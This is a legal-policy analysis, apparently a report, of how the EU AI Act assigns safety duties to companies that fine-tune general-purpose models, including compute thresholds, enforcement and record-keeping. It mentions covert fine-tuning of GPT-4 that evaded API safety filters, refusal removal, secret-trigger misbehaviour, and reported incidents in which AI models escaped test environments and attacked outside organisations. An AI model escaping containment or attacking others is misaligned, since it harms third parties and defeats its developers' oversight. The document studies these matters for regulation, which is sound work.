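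These documents are still useful as evidence. The AI Office may consider technical standards, including those on cybersecurity and governance, when it assesses compliance. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards where they cover the same matters as the Code. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help the Llama company show that it has assigned responsibility for risks and keeps proper records. The certificate would not show whether the modified model's 58% score on laboratory problems is acceptable, so the company also needs test results.

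### The three routes for the Llama company

| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standard | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main safety documents | Framework and Model Report | Those the standard requires | The company's own equivalents, a report on its measures and probably a gap analysis |
| Time | At least nine weeks from the start of training to release | Probably years before the company could use one | About as long for the same tests, plus the gap analysis |
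| Who has to make the case | The company, by showing that it follows the Code | The AI Office, if it doubts compliance | The company, by showing that its own measures are adequate |
| Exposure | Checks focus on the Code, and fines may be lower | Lowest, for the duties the standard covers | Probably more requests for information and access |

The nine weeks consist of the 34-day training run and at least four weeks of final testing. Showing compliance by other means wouldn't save much of that time, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation whether or not the company signs the Code. Doing so would free the company from the Code's deadlines for the Framework, but the reasons for setting limits before testing would still apply.

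Other means are mainly attractive to a company that wants to leave something out. For the Llama company, part of the gap analysis might look like this:

| Measure in the Code | The company's alternative | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Assess all four specified risks | Assess only chemical and biological risks | Poor, unless the Commission accepts the change-only reading of Article 55 |
| Use outside evaluators for each risk | Use them for biology, and rely on its own large tests to show that hacking hasn't improved | Fairly good, since the Code allows something similar |
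| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Pay one independent laboratory to test the model every six months | Uncertain, since one laboratory may miss what others would find |
| Send a Model Report in the Code's form | Send the same information in another form | Good |

The first alternative would save the most money but is the hardest to defend. The second would save the cost of outside hacking tests, but the company may also be able to avoid that cost under the Code by using the original Llama as a safe reference model. The last would save almost nothing.

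Signing the safety chapter is therefore probably the better choice for this company. It has to study the Code's measures either way, and by signing it avoids defending each departure from them. Other means make more sense for a company with a strong technical reason for departing from the Code's measures, such as a more reliable way to test its model. That company should show its gap analysis to the AI Office before the training run ends, while it still has time to arrange the tests it hoped to avoid.

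## Fine-tuning below the criterion and who answers for its risks

Most companies that fine-tune a systemic-risk model will never have the duties described so far. A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens, for example, uses only 0.006% of the original compute. The European Commission set the threshold high so that "the vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without excessive regulation, according to its FAQ. But a small modification can still make a model more dangerous, and under the Act, the company that trained the original model is mostly responsible for dealing with that risk.

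### What the original provider must foresee

An original provider's responsibility for what other companies do to its model has to be inferred from Article 55, because no article states it. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, and fine-tuning is one way of using a model. The European Commission (2025) indirectly supports this reading, since its reasoning about foreseeability implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller modifications.

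The Code of Practice is more concrete. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter, signatories must consider sources of risk that include how they release the model and how easily attackers could remove its guardrails. They must also test important safeguards against fine-tuning attacks and consider how likely those safeguards are to weaken later. They may have to update their safety report after a serious incident or near miss with a "similar model". A lightly fine-tuned version will often count as one, because the definition covers models with materially similar capabilities and tendencies.

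Taken literally, the Commission's reasoning would require providers to foresee an enormous amount. A customer fine-tuning one of the largest models could spend well over $100 million on training and stay below the one-third criterion, and no provider can test everything such a customer might do. But a provider can foresee the main kinds of modification, such as removing refusals, training on published biology papers or running reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and it seems fair to limit the duty to those.

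Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who has to document a small modification, and infers that the original provider remains responsible even if it didn't make the change. That is hard to accept for documentation, because the guidelines treat further training as part of the original model's lifecycle only if the original provider does it or has it done. A provider such as Meta also can't describe training data it has never seen. Williams and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. More likely, nobody has to document most small modifications, which Orrick recognises would frustrate the Act's transparency aims.

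Orrick argues that a fine-tuner below the threshold still becomes a provider if it sells the modified model under its own name. But nearly every fine-tuner does that, so this exception would make most of them providers and defeat the purpose of a high threshold.

For some models, nobody has to foresee systemic risks yet. If the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold and the Commission hasn't designated it, its provider has no duties under Article 55. And Meta has until August 2027 to comply with Article 55 for Llama 3.1 405B.

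### Contract terms

Fine-tuners owe the original provider no information under the Act, so the provider has to get it by contract. Orrick suggests requiring licensees to:

- report modifications promptly and supply enough documentation for the provider to meet its own duties;
- allow audits;
- stay within limits on how they may modify the model;
- pay the cost of updating the provider's regulatory documents;
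- cover any fine the provider receives because of the licensee's breach.

The reporting term is probably the most valuable, but it has to depend on what the licensee does as well as on how much compute it uses. If it depended only on compute, the provider would miss small dangerous runs while receiving reports of large harmless ones. A bank that licenses a model's weights might therefore have to report any training run above 1% of the original compute, and a run of any size that uses pathogen data or changes the safety training.

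An indemnity is worth only as much as the licensee can pay, and it doesn't prevent the harm. Audits work better, but they are so expensive that a provider with thousands of licensees will audit very few. Orrick also suggests a clause under which a licensee that releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. The parties can't decide by contract who is a provider under the Act, but the licensee can promise to carry out a provider's duties.

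A duty in an open licence to report every modification or submit to audits could make the provider lose the Act's open-source exemption. However, the Commission allows specific safety terms that reasonably restrict use in areas where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Orrick advises providers to check any restriction carefully, because nobody has defined which terms qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so their providers can add strict terms without losing anything under the Act, but they can't enforce those terms against people they can't identify.

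### Screening fine-tuning through an API

A provider has much more control if customers fine-tune the model on its servers. It also has more reason to use that control, because the Commission would probably consider a provider that keeps the weights to be modifying its own model, which would make it responsible for every customised version.

The provider can check the customer's identity, scan the uploaded examples, limit the amount of training, test the result and watch how people use it. If something looks wrong, it can cut off access. Williams and colleagues suggest, for example, blocking or more closely scrutinizing fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original compute. They write that many developers already claim to monitor customers' activity and that some limit the rate of fine-tuning.

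Scanning the examples catches the obvious cases, such as a dataset of instructions for making nerve agents, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs a month, 10 of them malicious, and the scanner catches 90% of the malicious jobs but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 109 jobs to find nine malicious ones, and the scanner would miss the tenth.

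A careful attacker can also disguise the data. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. The method evaded inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Scanning also can't help when the data is harmless but training on it still weakens the model's refusals.

The provider should therefore also test each customised model before the customer can use it. Running 3,000 dangerous requests through a 405-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 tokens each, takes about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which costs roughly $4 on the assumptions in the main example. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real cost might be several times higher, but a provider could still afford to run the tests for every job. The tests would detect a model that has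 broadly stopped refusing dangerous requests, but would probably miss one that misbehaves only when it receives a secret code.

Close monitoring also has drawbacks for customers. Williams and colleagues warn that it could encourage widespread surveillance, especially if providers have to store conversations for long periods, and that providers under pressure may simply ban useful modifications.

### Testing before an open release

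Once a provider publishes the weights, it can't screen later training jobs or revoke anyone's access. Its main chance to control the risk comes before release, when it can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss.

The provider then has to allow for attackers who do better than its own staff. Williams and colleagues call such allowances "buffers", and they work like the Code's safety margin. Suppose a provider won't publish any model that solves more than 50% of a set of laboratory problems. If its model solves 47% after the provider's best attempt at fine-tuning, a buffer of 5 points brings the figure to 52%, so the provider keeps the weights private.

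Even a good buffer may not last, because fine-tuning methods improve and the published weights stay available. The provider can keep testing the model after release and warn people about what it finds, but it can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

| Tool | Fine-tuning through an API | Weights licensed to a known company | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audit terms | Useful, though the provider already sees most of the activity | Useful, and often the only source of information | Fail against anonymous users |
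| Limits on use | The provider can cut off access | The provider can sue or end the licence | Restrain only those who obey licences |
| Checking customers' identity | Works | Works | Fails |
| Screening training jobs | Works, with gaps | Fails unless the licensee cooperates | Fails |
| Worst-case testing before release | Useful | Useful | Essential |
| A channel for reporting incidents | Useful | Useful | Useful, but relies on goodwill |

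The Code requires the last tool, which is one of the few that still work after an open release. However, someone who removed a model's refusals on purpose is unlikely to use it.

### When a change of purpose makes a company a provider

A small fine-tuner can still become a provider under Article 25, but of a high-risk AI system rather than a general-purpose model. Regardless of how much compute it uses, this happens if the company takes a system that isn't high-risk and changes its intended purpose to a high-risk one, such as recruitment, credit scoring, or life or health insurance. The company then has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check before release that the system complies with the Act).

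Hacker and Holweg read the rule strictly. In their view, an HR department that uses ChatGPT to initially screen a few candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't trained anything and people check the results. A company that fine-tunes a model on a thousand old job applications to rank new ones is a clearer case, since it has plainly given the system a new purpose. But they don't count car insurance as a high-risk use, so a chatbot that assesses drivers would stay outside the rule even if it discriminated against some of them.

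Article 25 also covers a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or that substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment didn't cover it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose.

The change of provider can create work for other companies. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, even companies outside the high-risk fields may have to support a customer that has moved into one. The main high-risk rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so none of this is urgent yet.

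Article 25 does little about systemic risk. A chatbot that no longer refuses harmful requests and helps people make pathogens isn't high-risk under the Act unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes. So a company can owe extensive duties for fine-tuning a model to sort job applications but none for fine-tuning it to answer questions about weapons.

### Liability for harm

A fine-tuner below the criterion may still have to pay for harm it causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Hacker and Holweg want courts to treat a company as the manufacturer of a modified model whenever it counts as a new provider under the AI Act. But the Commission's FAQ states that the guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a company that isn't a new provider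 because it used only 5% of the original compute can't rely on that as a defence in a product liability case.

National law covers other harms, such as defamation. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it failed to act after learning about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to language models and to companies that fine-tune them. If the original model and the modification both contributed to the harm, the injured person may be able to claim full compensation from either the original provider or the company that modified the model.

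Liability gives fine-tuners a reason to be careful without making each of them file reports. But outside product liability, the injured person usually has to prove fault, which is difficult when several companies have worked on a model. Liability is also a poor remedy for catastrophes. A start-up with €2 million can't compensate the victims of an epidemic, so the threat of a claim for more than that won't make it any more careful.

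### Is compute the right trigger?

Williams and colleagues suggest that a criterion for regulating fine-tuners should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not too broad.

The one-third compute criterion avoids covering too many companies. Article 55 duties would be absurd for a company that spent an afternoon training a model on 5,000 customer letters, and the criterion reliably excludes such companies. This also matters for competition, because compliance costs burden small firms more than Google.

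Fine-tuning compute is also fairly easy to measure. A fine-tuner can calculate it before training starts, without running any safety tests, and an authority can check the result against training logs or cloud bills. The main difficulty is finding out how much compute was used to train the original model.

Compute is a poor proxy for risk. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These gains were on particular benchmarks, and some came from better prompts or tools rather than training. Still, if 1% can have such effects, a criterion that ignores everything below 33% will miss a lot. In experiments on refusals and misalignment, a few hundred or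 a few thousand examples were also enough to seriously worsen a model's behaviour.

The criterion also covers harmless projects. A company that trained Llama on 6 trillion tokens of novels and newspapers would have the same duties as one that trained it on chemistry and biology texts.

Compute is a much better trigger for the documentation duties than for the safety duties. Fine-tuning that uses a large share of the original model's training compute usually adds a lot of new data to describe, but whether it makes the model more dangerous depends mainly on what the data contains.

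### Staying below the threshold on purpose

Williams and colleagues also want a criterion that is hard to game. Companies can keep their share of compute below one-third in several ways, the simplest of which is to split the training into stages. But one company's runs should probably count together, and Orrick advises fine-tuners to keep a running total of their compute.

A group of companies could divide the work instead. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that sets up a subsidiary to train a model on data the parent isn't allowed to use. This shouldn't work well in the EU. If the subsidiary acts on the parent's behalf, the training is part of the original model's lifecycle and the parent answers for it. Even if the subsidiary is independent enough to count as a separate fine-tuner, the parent can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the modification. Unrelated start-ups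 with a common investor are harder to deal with. Williams and colleagues mention regulating whoever has economic control over the development as a possible solution.

A fine-tuner can also stay below the criterion by choosing a different original model. Fine-tuning on 6 trillion tokens amounts to 38% of Llama 3.1 405B's training but only about 20% of Kimi K2.5's, which used roughly 30 trillion tokens. Companies have good commercial reasons to prefer a newer model, so the AI Office could hardly treat this choice as evasion.

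Distillation creates the largest gap, since a company can leave the compute used to train the teacher model out of its count. Hacker and Holweg would close this gap by generally treating a distilled model as a new model, whatever the compute. That rule would be simple, but it would cover a company that makes a small, cheap copy of a model for phones, unless the copy was too narrow to count as general-purpose.

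The Commission can counter all of these tactics by applying its broader test of significant change, which doesn't depend on compute. But it would first have to find out about the modification, and companies below the threshold don't notify anyone.

### Adding a check on consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", in which the fine-tuner assesses how its modification could affect everyone concerned. If the scan reveals a major risk, the fine-tuner would become a provider even if it used very little compute. They wrote mainly about the April 2025 draft, but the proposal would also fit the final guidelines.

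The scan borrows from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method engineers use to rank the ways a product could fail. In its common form, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood (O, for occurrence) and how hard it is to detect (D), and multiply the scores:

$$R = S \cdot O \cdot D$$

For a model that a company trains to format invoices, a wrong total might score 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 (severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection). For a model trained on unpublished pathogen data, help with a weapon might score 10 × 3 × 8 = 240. But the formula is known to be one that can underrate catastrophic risks. If the company thinks the weapon scenario is very unlikely and easy to detect, the score falls to 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, below the invoice error. A fine-tuner using this method should therefore examine every failure with the highest severity separately, whatever its score.

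Hacker and Holweg also apply the test to changes that involve no training. A search tool connected to an ordinary company archive would pass, but one connected to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably wouldn't. Minor modifications would need only an internal analysis and some documentation, without testing before release.

Unlike the compute criterion, this scan would catch a company that removes a model's refusals. But the fine-tuner does the scan itself, so a malicious or careless company will find nothing. An honest company may find nothing either, because effects such as emergent misalignment are hard to predict without tests. Hacker and Holweg would also usually treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as a substantial modification unless tests show that the risks haven't changed. That goes too far, because many companies use it only to adjust a chatbot's tone.

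### Targeting companies that remove safeguards

Williams and colleagues propose a narrower trigger. It applies only if the original model is already regulated, and then only to fine-tuners that either:

- significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly; or
- had other reasons to believe that their modification could create unacceptable risk.

Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute. A suggested starting point for the compute level is 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. In the EU that would be 10^24 FLOP, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 410 billion tokens, or 2.6% of its original training.

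A fine-tuner that met the test would register with the authorities. It would then have to show either that its changes didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase, for example by adding safeguards or using the model only in a restricted environment. This would be much less work than repeating everything Article 55 requires.

The table applies the three approaches to the same modifications of a systemic-risk model.

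| Modification | One-third criterion alone | Hacker and Holweg | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 customer letters | No duties | No provider duties, if the scan finds nothing serious | No duties |
| Removing refusals with a few hundred examples | No duties | Provider duties | Registration and a safety argument |
| A small set of unpublished pathogen data | No duties | Provider duties | Registration and a safety argument |
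| 6 trillion tokens of novels and newspapers added to Llama | Provider duties | Provider duties, unless strong evidence shows no added risk | Probably registration and a short safety argument |
| Harmless-looking data that unexpectedly causes misalignment | No duties | Probably no provider duties | Probably no duties |

None of the three handles the last case. Only testing would reveal the problem, and requiring every fine-tuner to test thoroughly isn't practical. The original provider could at least warn customers about kinds of data known to cause problems.

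### Putting the duties on original providers

Lawmakers could also leave small fine-tuners alone and require more of the original providers. Hacker and Holweg, writing about which models the Act should cover, argue on economic grounds for regulating at the source, since one developer can usually add a safeguard more cheaply than a thousand of its customers can. Williams and colleagues expect such duties to be necessary. They would require original developers to identify which modifications are likely to create unacceptable risk and to guard against them where feasible. Governments would also publish voluntary guidance and watch for harm from modified models. They would regulate fine-tuners directly only if these measures weren't enough.

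The EU's present rules come close to making the original provider answer for these risks unless the fine-tuning meets the one-third criterion. This works reasonably well for models offered through an API. When the weights are open, the original provider loses most of its means of preventing harm on the day of release, and the fine-tuner becomes the only company that can still prevent it. If the fine-tuner has no duties, the regulator can't order it to do anything under these rules.

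The best addition would probably be the trigger for knowingly removing safeguards. A company knows whether it has trained a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the rule would place almost no burden on ordinary fine-tuners. The Commission could arguably add it to the guidelines as another sign of a significant change in systemic risk, without waiting for new legislation. The rule would reach companies that sell "uncensored" models, though it wouldn't stop anonymous hobbyists.

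### How American states treat fine-tuning

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new regulated model. Below that level, the modified version was a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The EU rules only imply a similar duty for the original developer.

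SB 1047 set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's is a third of the compute used to train the original model. The two are almost the same for an original trained with 10^26 FLOP. For one trained with 5 × 10^26, the Commission's threshold rises to 1.7 × 10^26, so SB 1047's was much stricter. The bill's $10 million minimum would have excluded small fine-tuners. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that are just as dangerous. That is also the main objection to the Commission's criterion.

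SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. The better reading is that a fine-tuner is covered only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. That much compute would cost over $100 million on the assumptions in the main example. Even if a court read the definition more broadly, to include someone who adds a small amount of training to a model already above the threshold, a small company would owe only the lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report and reporting critical incidents. The duty to publish a full safety framework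 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 would not cover the company in the main example on either reading, because the original and additional training total about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have regulated a model distilled from a regulated one if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This rule would have narrowed the gap that the EU guidelines leave open. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow SB 53 more closely. From January 2027, its main duties will apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so they are unlikely to affect a small fine-tuner.

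Illinois's SB 315 also focuses on large developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model wouldn't need an audit, however dangerous its version was.

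## How the AI Office can enforce unclear duties

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and make them hand over information, open their models to testing, reduce risks or take their models off the market. Because these powers cover only providers, the AI Office must decide that a fine-tuner is a provider before using them against it. It will often also have to decide what Article 55 requires of that company.

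### What the Commission can order

The AI Office usually starts with a technical compliance dialogue, in which it discusses a company's practices with the company's staff. In an FAQ on enforcement, the European Commission calls these dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

The AI Office's mildest formal power is to request information. *Article 91*, which the European Commission publishes online, lets the Office ask a provider for its documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A company can have its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

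The AI Office can also test the model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or if the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, alerts it to a systemic risk (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand the weights, the source code, access to the machines that host the model and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the testers did. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company that fine-tuned downloaded weights can supply all this access for its own version.

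If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. For example, a fine-tuner might commit to selling only to vetted laboratories.

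In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs only to find an apparent (prima facie) infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. When the law is unclear, a fine-tuner with a respectable argument about Article 55 could therefore lose months of sales before anyone decides whether the argument is right.

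### Fines and deadlines

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so for nearly every start-up the maximum is €15 million. That is more than seven times the turnover of a company with €2 million in sales. The European Commission's *Article 101*, its copy of the rule on fines, contains no lower maximum for small companies, although every fine has to be proportionate. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access, but Article 101 has a single ceiling for all infringements.)

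Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The company can ask for more time. It can also see the evidence, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted file. So if the Commission has used confidential documents from the original provider, a fine-tuner's advisers may be able to read test results that its staff have never seen.

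The Commission has five years from the day the infringement ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including an information request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. A pending court case extends that limit.

### If the company denies that it is a provider

Article 91 lets the Commission send requests to "the provider". A fine-tuner that used 5% of the original model's training compute could reply that it isn't a provider, so the request has no legal basis. It might be right, but if a court later disagreed, then by not complying the company would have committed a separate infringement, which carries the same maximum fine as breaking Article 55.

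The safer course is to answer the questions and state in the same letter that the company doesn't accept that it is a provider. The AI Office probably wants to see the calculation and test results that support this position anyway.

If the company that modified the model isn't a provider, the AI Office could only turn to the original provider. Ordering that provider to withdraw the original model wouldn't remove modified copies of open weights. The AI Office would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that a dangerous modification significantly changed the systemic risk. A company that removed a model's refusals would be an obvious test case for that argument.

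### How a case would reach a fine-tuner

A fine-tuner above the one-third criterion should notify the AI Office. The Office depends on other sources to find out about fine-tuners below the criterion.

| Source | Who can use it | Would it reveal a small but dangerous modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The fine-tuner | No, because companies below the criterion don't notify |
| Complaint | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Only if a customer notices and objects |
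| Alert | The scientific panel | Yes, if the experts can get access to the model |
| Whistleblower report | People who work with the provider | Yes, if they know what the training did |
| Incident | The provider, the victims or the press | Yes, but usually after the harm |

Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complainant has to show that it builds an AI system on the model and explain how the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. For instance, a biotech firm that built a laboratory assistant on the modified Llama could complain that the company had never explained the model's limitations. The firm would have to give its name, which may deter it if it depends on the model. If the Commission opened proceedings because of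 the complaint, it would have to hear the firm before closing them.

Fine-tuners can use the same channel against original providers if they also build an AI system on the original model. This could help a company that never received the basic information Article 53 requires, but probably not one that wants red-team results.

The scientific panel is better placed to find a dangerous open model. If someone publishes an "uncensored" version of Kimi K3, for example, the panel's experts can test it without the company's permission. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 members, whose tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. Among the members are Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the proposal to target fine-tuners that knowingly remove safeguards, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote the study on measuring when a modified model becomes a new one.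 The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

Staff can report a company anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts reports from people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, and lets them answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. An employee of a small fine-tuner may not know whether the company is a provider, and so whether the tool is meant for them, but they could report it anyway and leave that question to the AI Office.

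The AI Office doesn't have to wait for any of this. Article 89, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, also allows it to take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers. That wording doesn't prevent it from downloading and testing a sample of modified models.

### The first requests

Mätzler reports that the first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release.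 Not all developers of the most advanced models received requests, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. A missing summary is probably the most likely reason for a fine-tuner that has become a provider to receive a first letter, because anyone can see that it is missing from the company's website, while the AI Office can't tell from outside whether the company has done its red-teaming.

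According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request gets a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission may plan to proceed this way, but Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so a company shouldn't count on getting one.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The next requests followed two incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

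The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that the questions to the two companies covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

The Commission may now open formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that it could do so that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, so it had not yet opened a formal investigation.

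Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the duties cover internal tests of models that aren't on the market yet, fine-tuners will also need secure test environments from the beginning of a training run. It would be unwise to wait for legal clarity before building them, since training and testing hacking skills can be dangerous even if the Act exempts these activities.

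### The draft rules of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, the Commission published draft procedural rules for investigations, asked for comments by 9 November, and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that they concern AI *systems* that the AI Office now supervises, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. They don't replace the July rules for providers of models.

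The AI Office's additional powers, such as inspections and daily penalties, could still apply to some fine-tuners. If a company that fine-tunes Llama becomes the provider of its modified model and sells a chatbot built on it, the company is arguably the provider of both the model and the system. The AI Office would then supervise the chatbot too, and could use these powers. If the company stayed below the criterion for becoming the model's provider, national authorities would normally supervise the chatbot, because Meta would still be the model's provider.

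### Was the 2024 prediction right?

Bertuzzi predicted that the AI Office would look beyond the top developers only if something went wrong, and so far that has mostly been right. The safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models, and the Commission's most serious inquiries followed incidents. Just before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to start with safety and security problems common to all providers.

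The copyright requests fit the prediction less well. The Commission contacted more than 30 companies, far more than the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk duties, and it didn't need an incident to do so.

These accounts don't mention any request, decision or complaint involving a fine-tuner. Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the August requests, so some may be fine-tuners. The Commission has confirmed requests to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both train their own models.

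Bertuzzi's alternative was for the AI Office to check samples of fine-tuned models and rely on scientists to raise the alarm. The scientists are now in place, but these accounts don't mention any sampling. One likely reason is a shortage of staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 people there worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. In early 2025, Hugging Face already hosted more than 22,000 models for each of them. Most are presumably harmless, but someone has to find the few that aren't. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

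Most fine-tuners will probably never hear from the AI Office. But if an incident occurred, the office would quickly contact the company involved, which would then have to explain decisions it may have made years earlier.

### What a fine-tuner should record

Suppose a company trains Llama 3.1 405B on 3 trillion tokens, mostly legal and financial documents. That is 19% of Meta's 15.6 trillion, so the company concludes that it isn't a provider. Its record might look like this:

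| Question | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Which model did it modify? | The exact version, the licence and any information from the original provider |
| How much compute did it use? | The 19% estimate, the token counts and method behind it, and any compute used to generate private training data |
| Did the model change significantly? | Results for both models on the same tests of refusals, biology, hacking and misaligned behaviour |
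| What did it conclude? | The reasons, the date, who decided and a copy of the guidelines as they stood |
| When must it check again? | Before the next training run, and certainly before the total reaches 5.2 trillion tokens |

The compute estimate should come first, because the company can make it before it spends any money. The test results matter most if there is a dispute. A proper evaluation takes at least four weeks, but the Commission can ask for a reply to its preliminary findings within three weeks. A company that starts testing when the findings arrive may have no results to send by the deadline.

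The record can be much shorter for a small fine-tuning job. A company that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer letters needs perhaps a page of calculations and an automated test of the model's refusals.

The company needs to check again after each run, however little compute the run used. It should also check again if it learns that the original model used less compute than it thought, or if the Commission designates that model as a systemic-risk model or changes the guidelines.

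The company should write this record assuming that the AI Office will read it. A careful note explaining why a 19% modification isn't significant will help. If an engineer warns by email that the model now gives instructions for nerve agents and nobody replies, that could help prove that an infringement was intentional. The Commission may be able to impose a fine up to ten years after an infringement ends, so the company should keep the record for at least ten years after it stops offering the model.

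### Asking the AI Office

The European Commission advises providers to engage with the AI Office. A fine-tuner whose case is unclear should do this before it commits to training, when it can still use less data, choose another original model or plan the tests it will need. It should ask a specific question, such as whether reinforcement learning attempts count towards its share, and give the figures, because asking whether it complies with the Act will probably get only a general answer.

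Asking the AI Office has drawbacks. The Office learns about a project it might never have noticed, and a company that ignores an unfavourable answer will find it hard to claim later that it made an honest mistake. An incomplete description also gives the company very little protection, because the answer will apply to a different model. Asking is still worthwhile for a company that is near the one-third criterion or trains on pathogen data. A company far below that criterion, at 0.006%, has no need to ask unless its data is dangerous.

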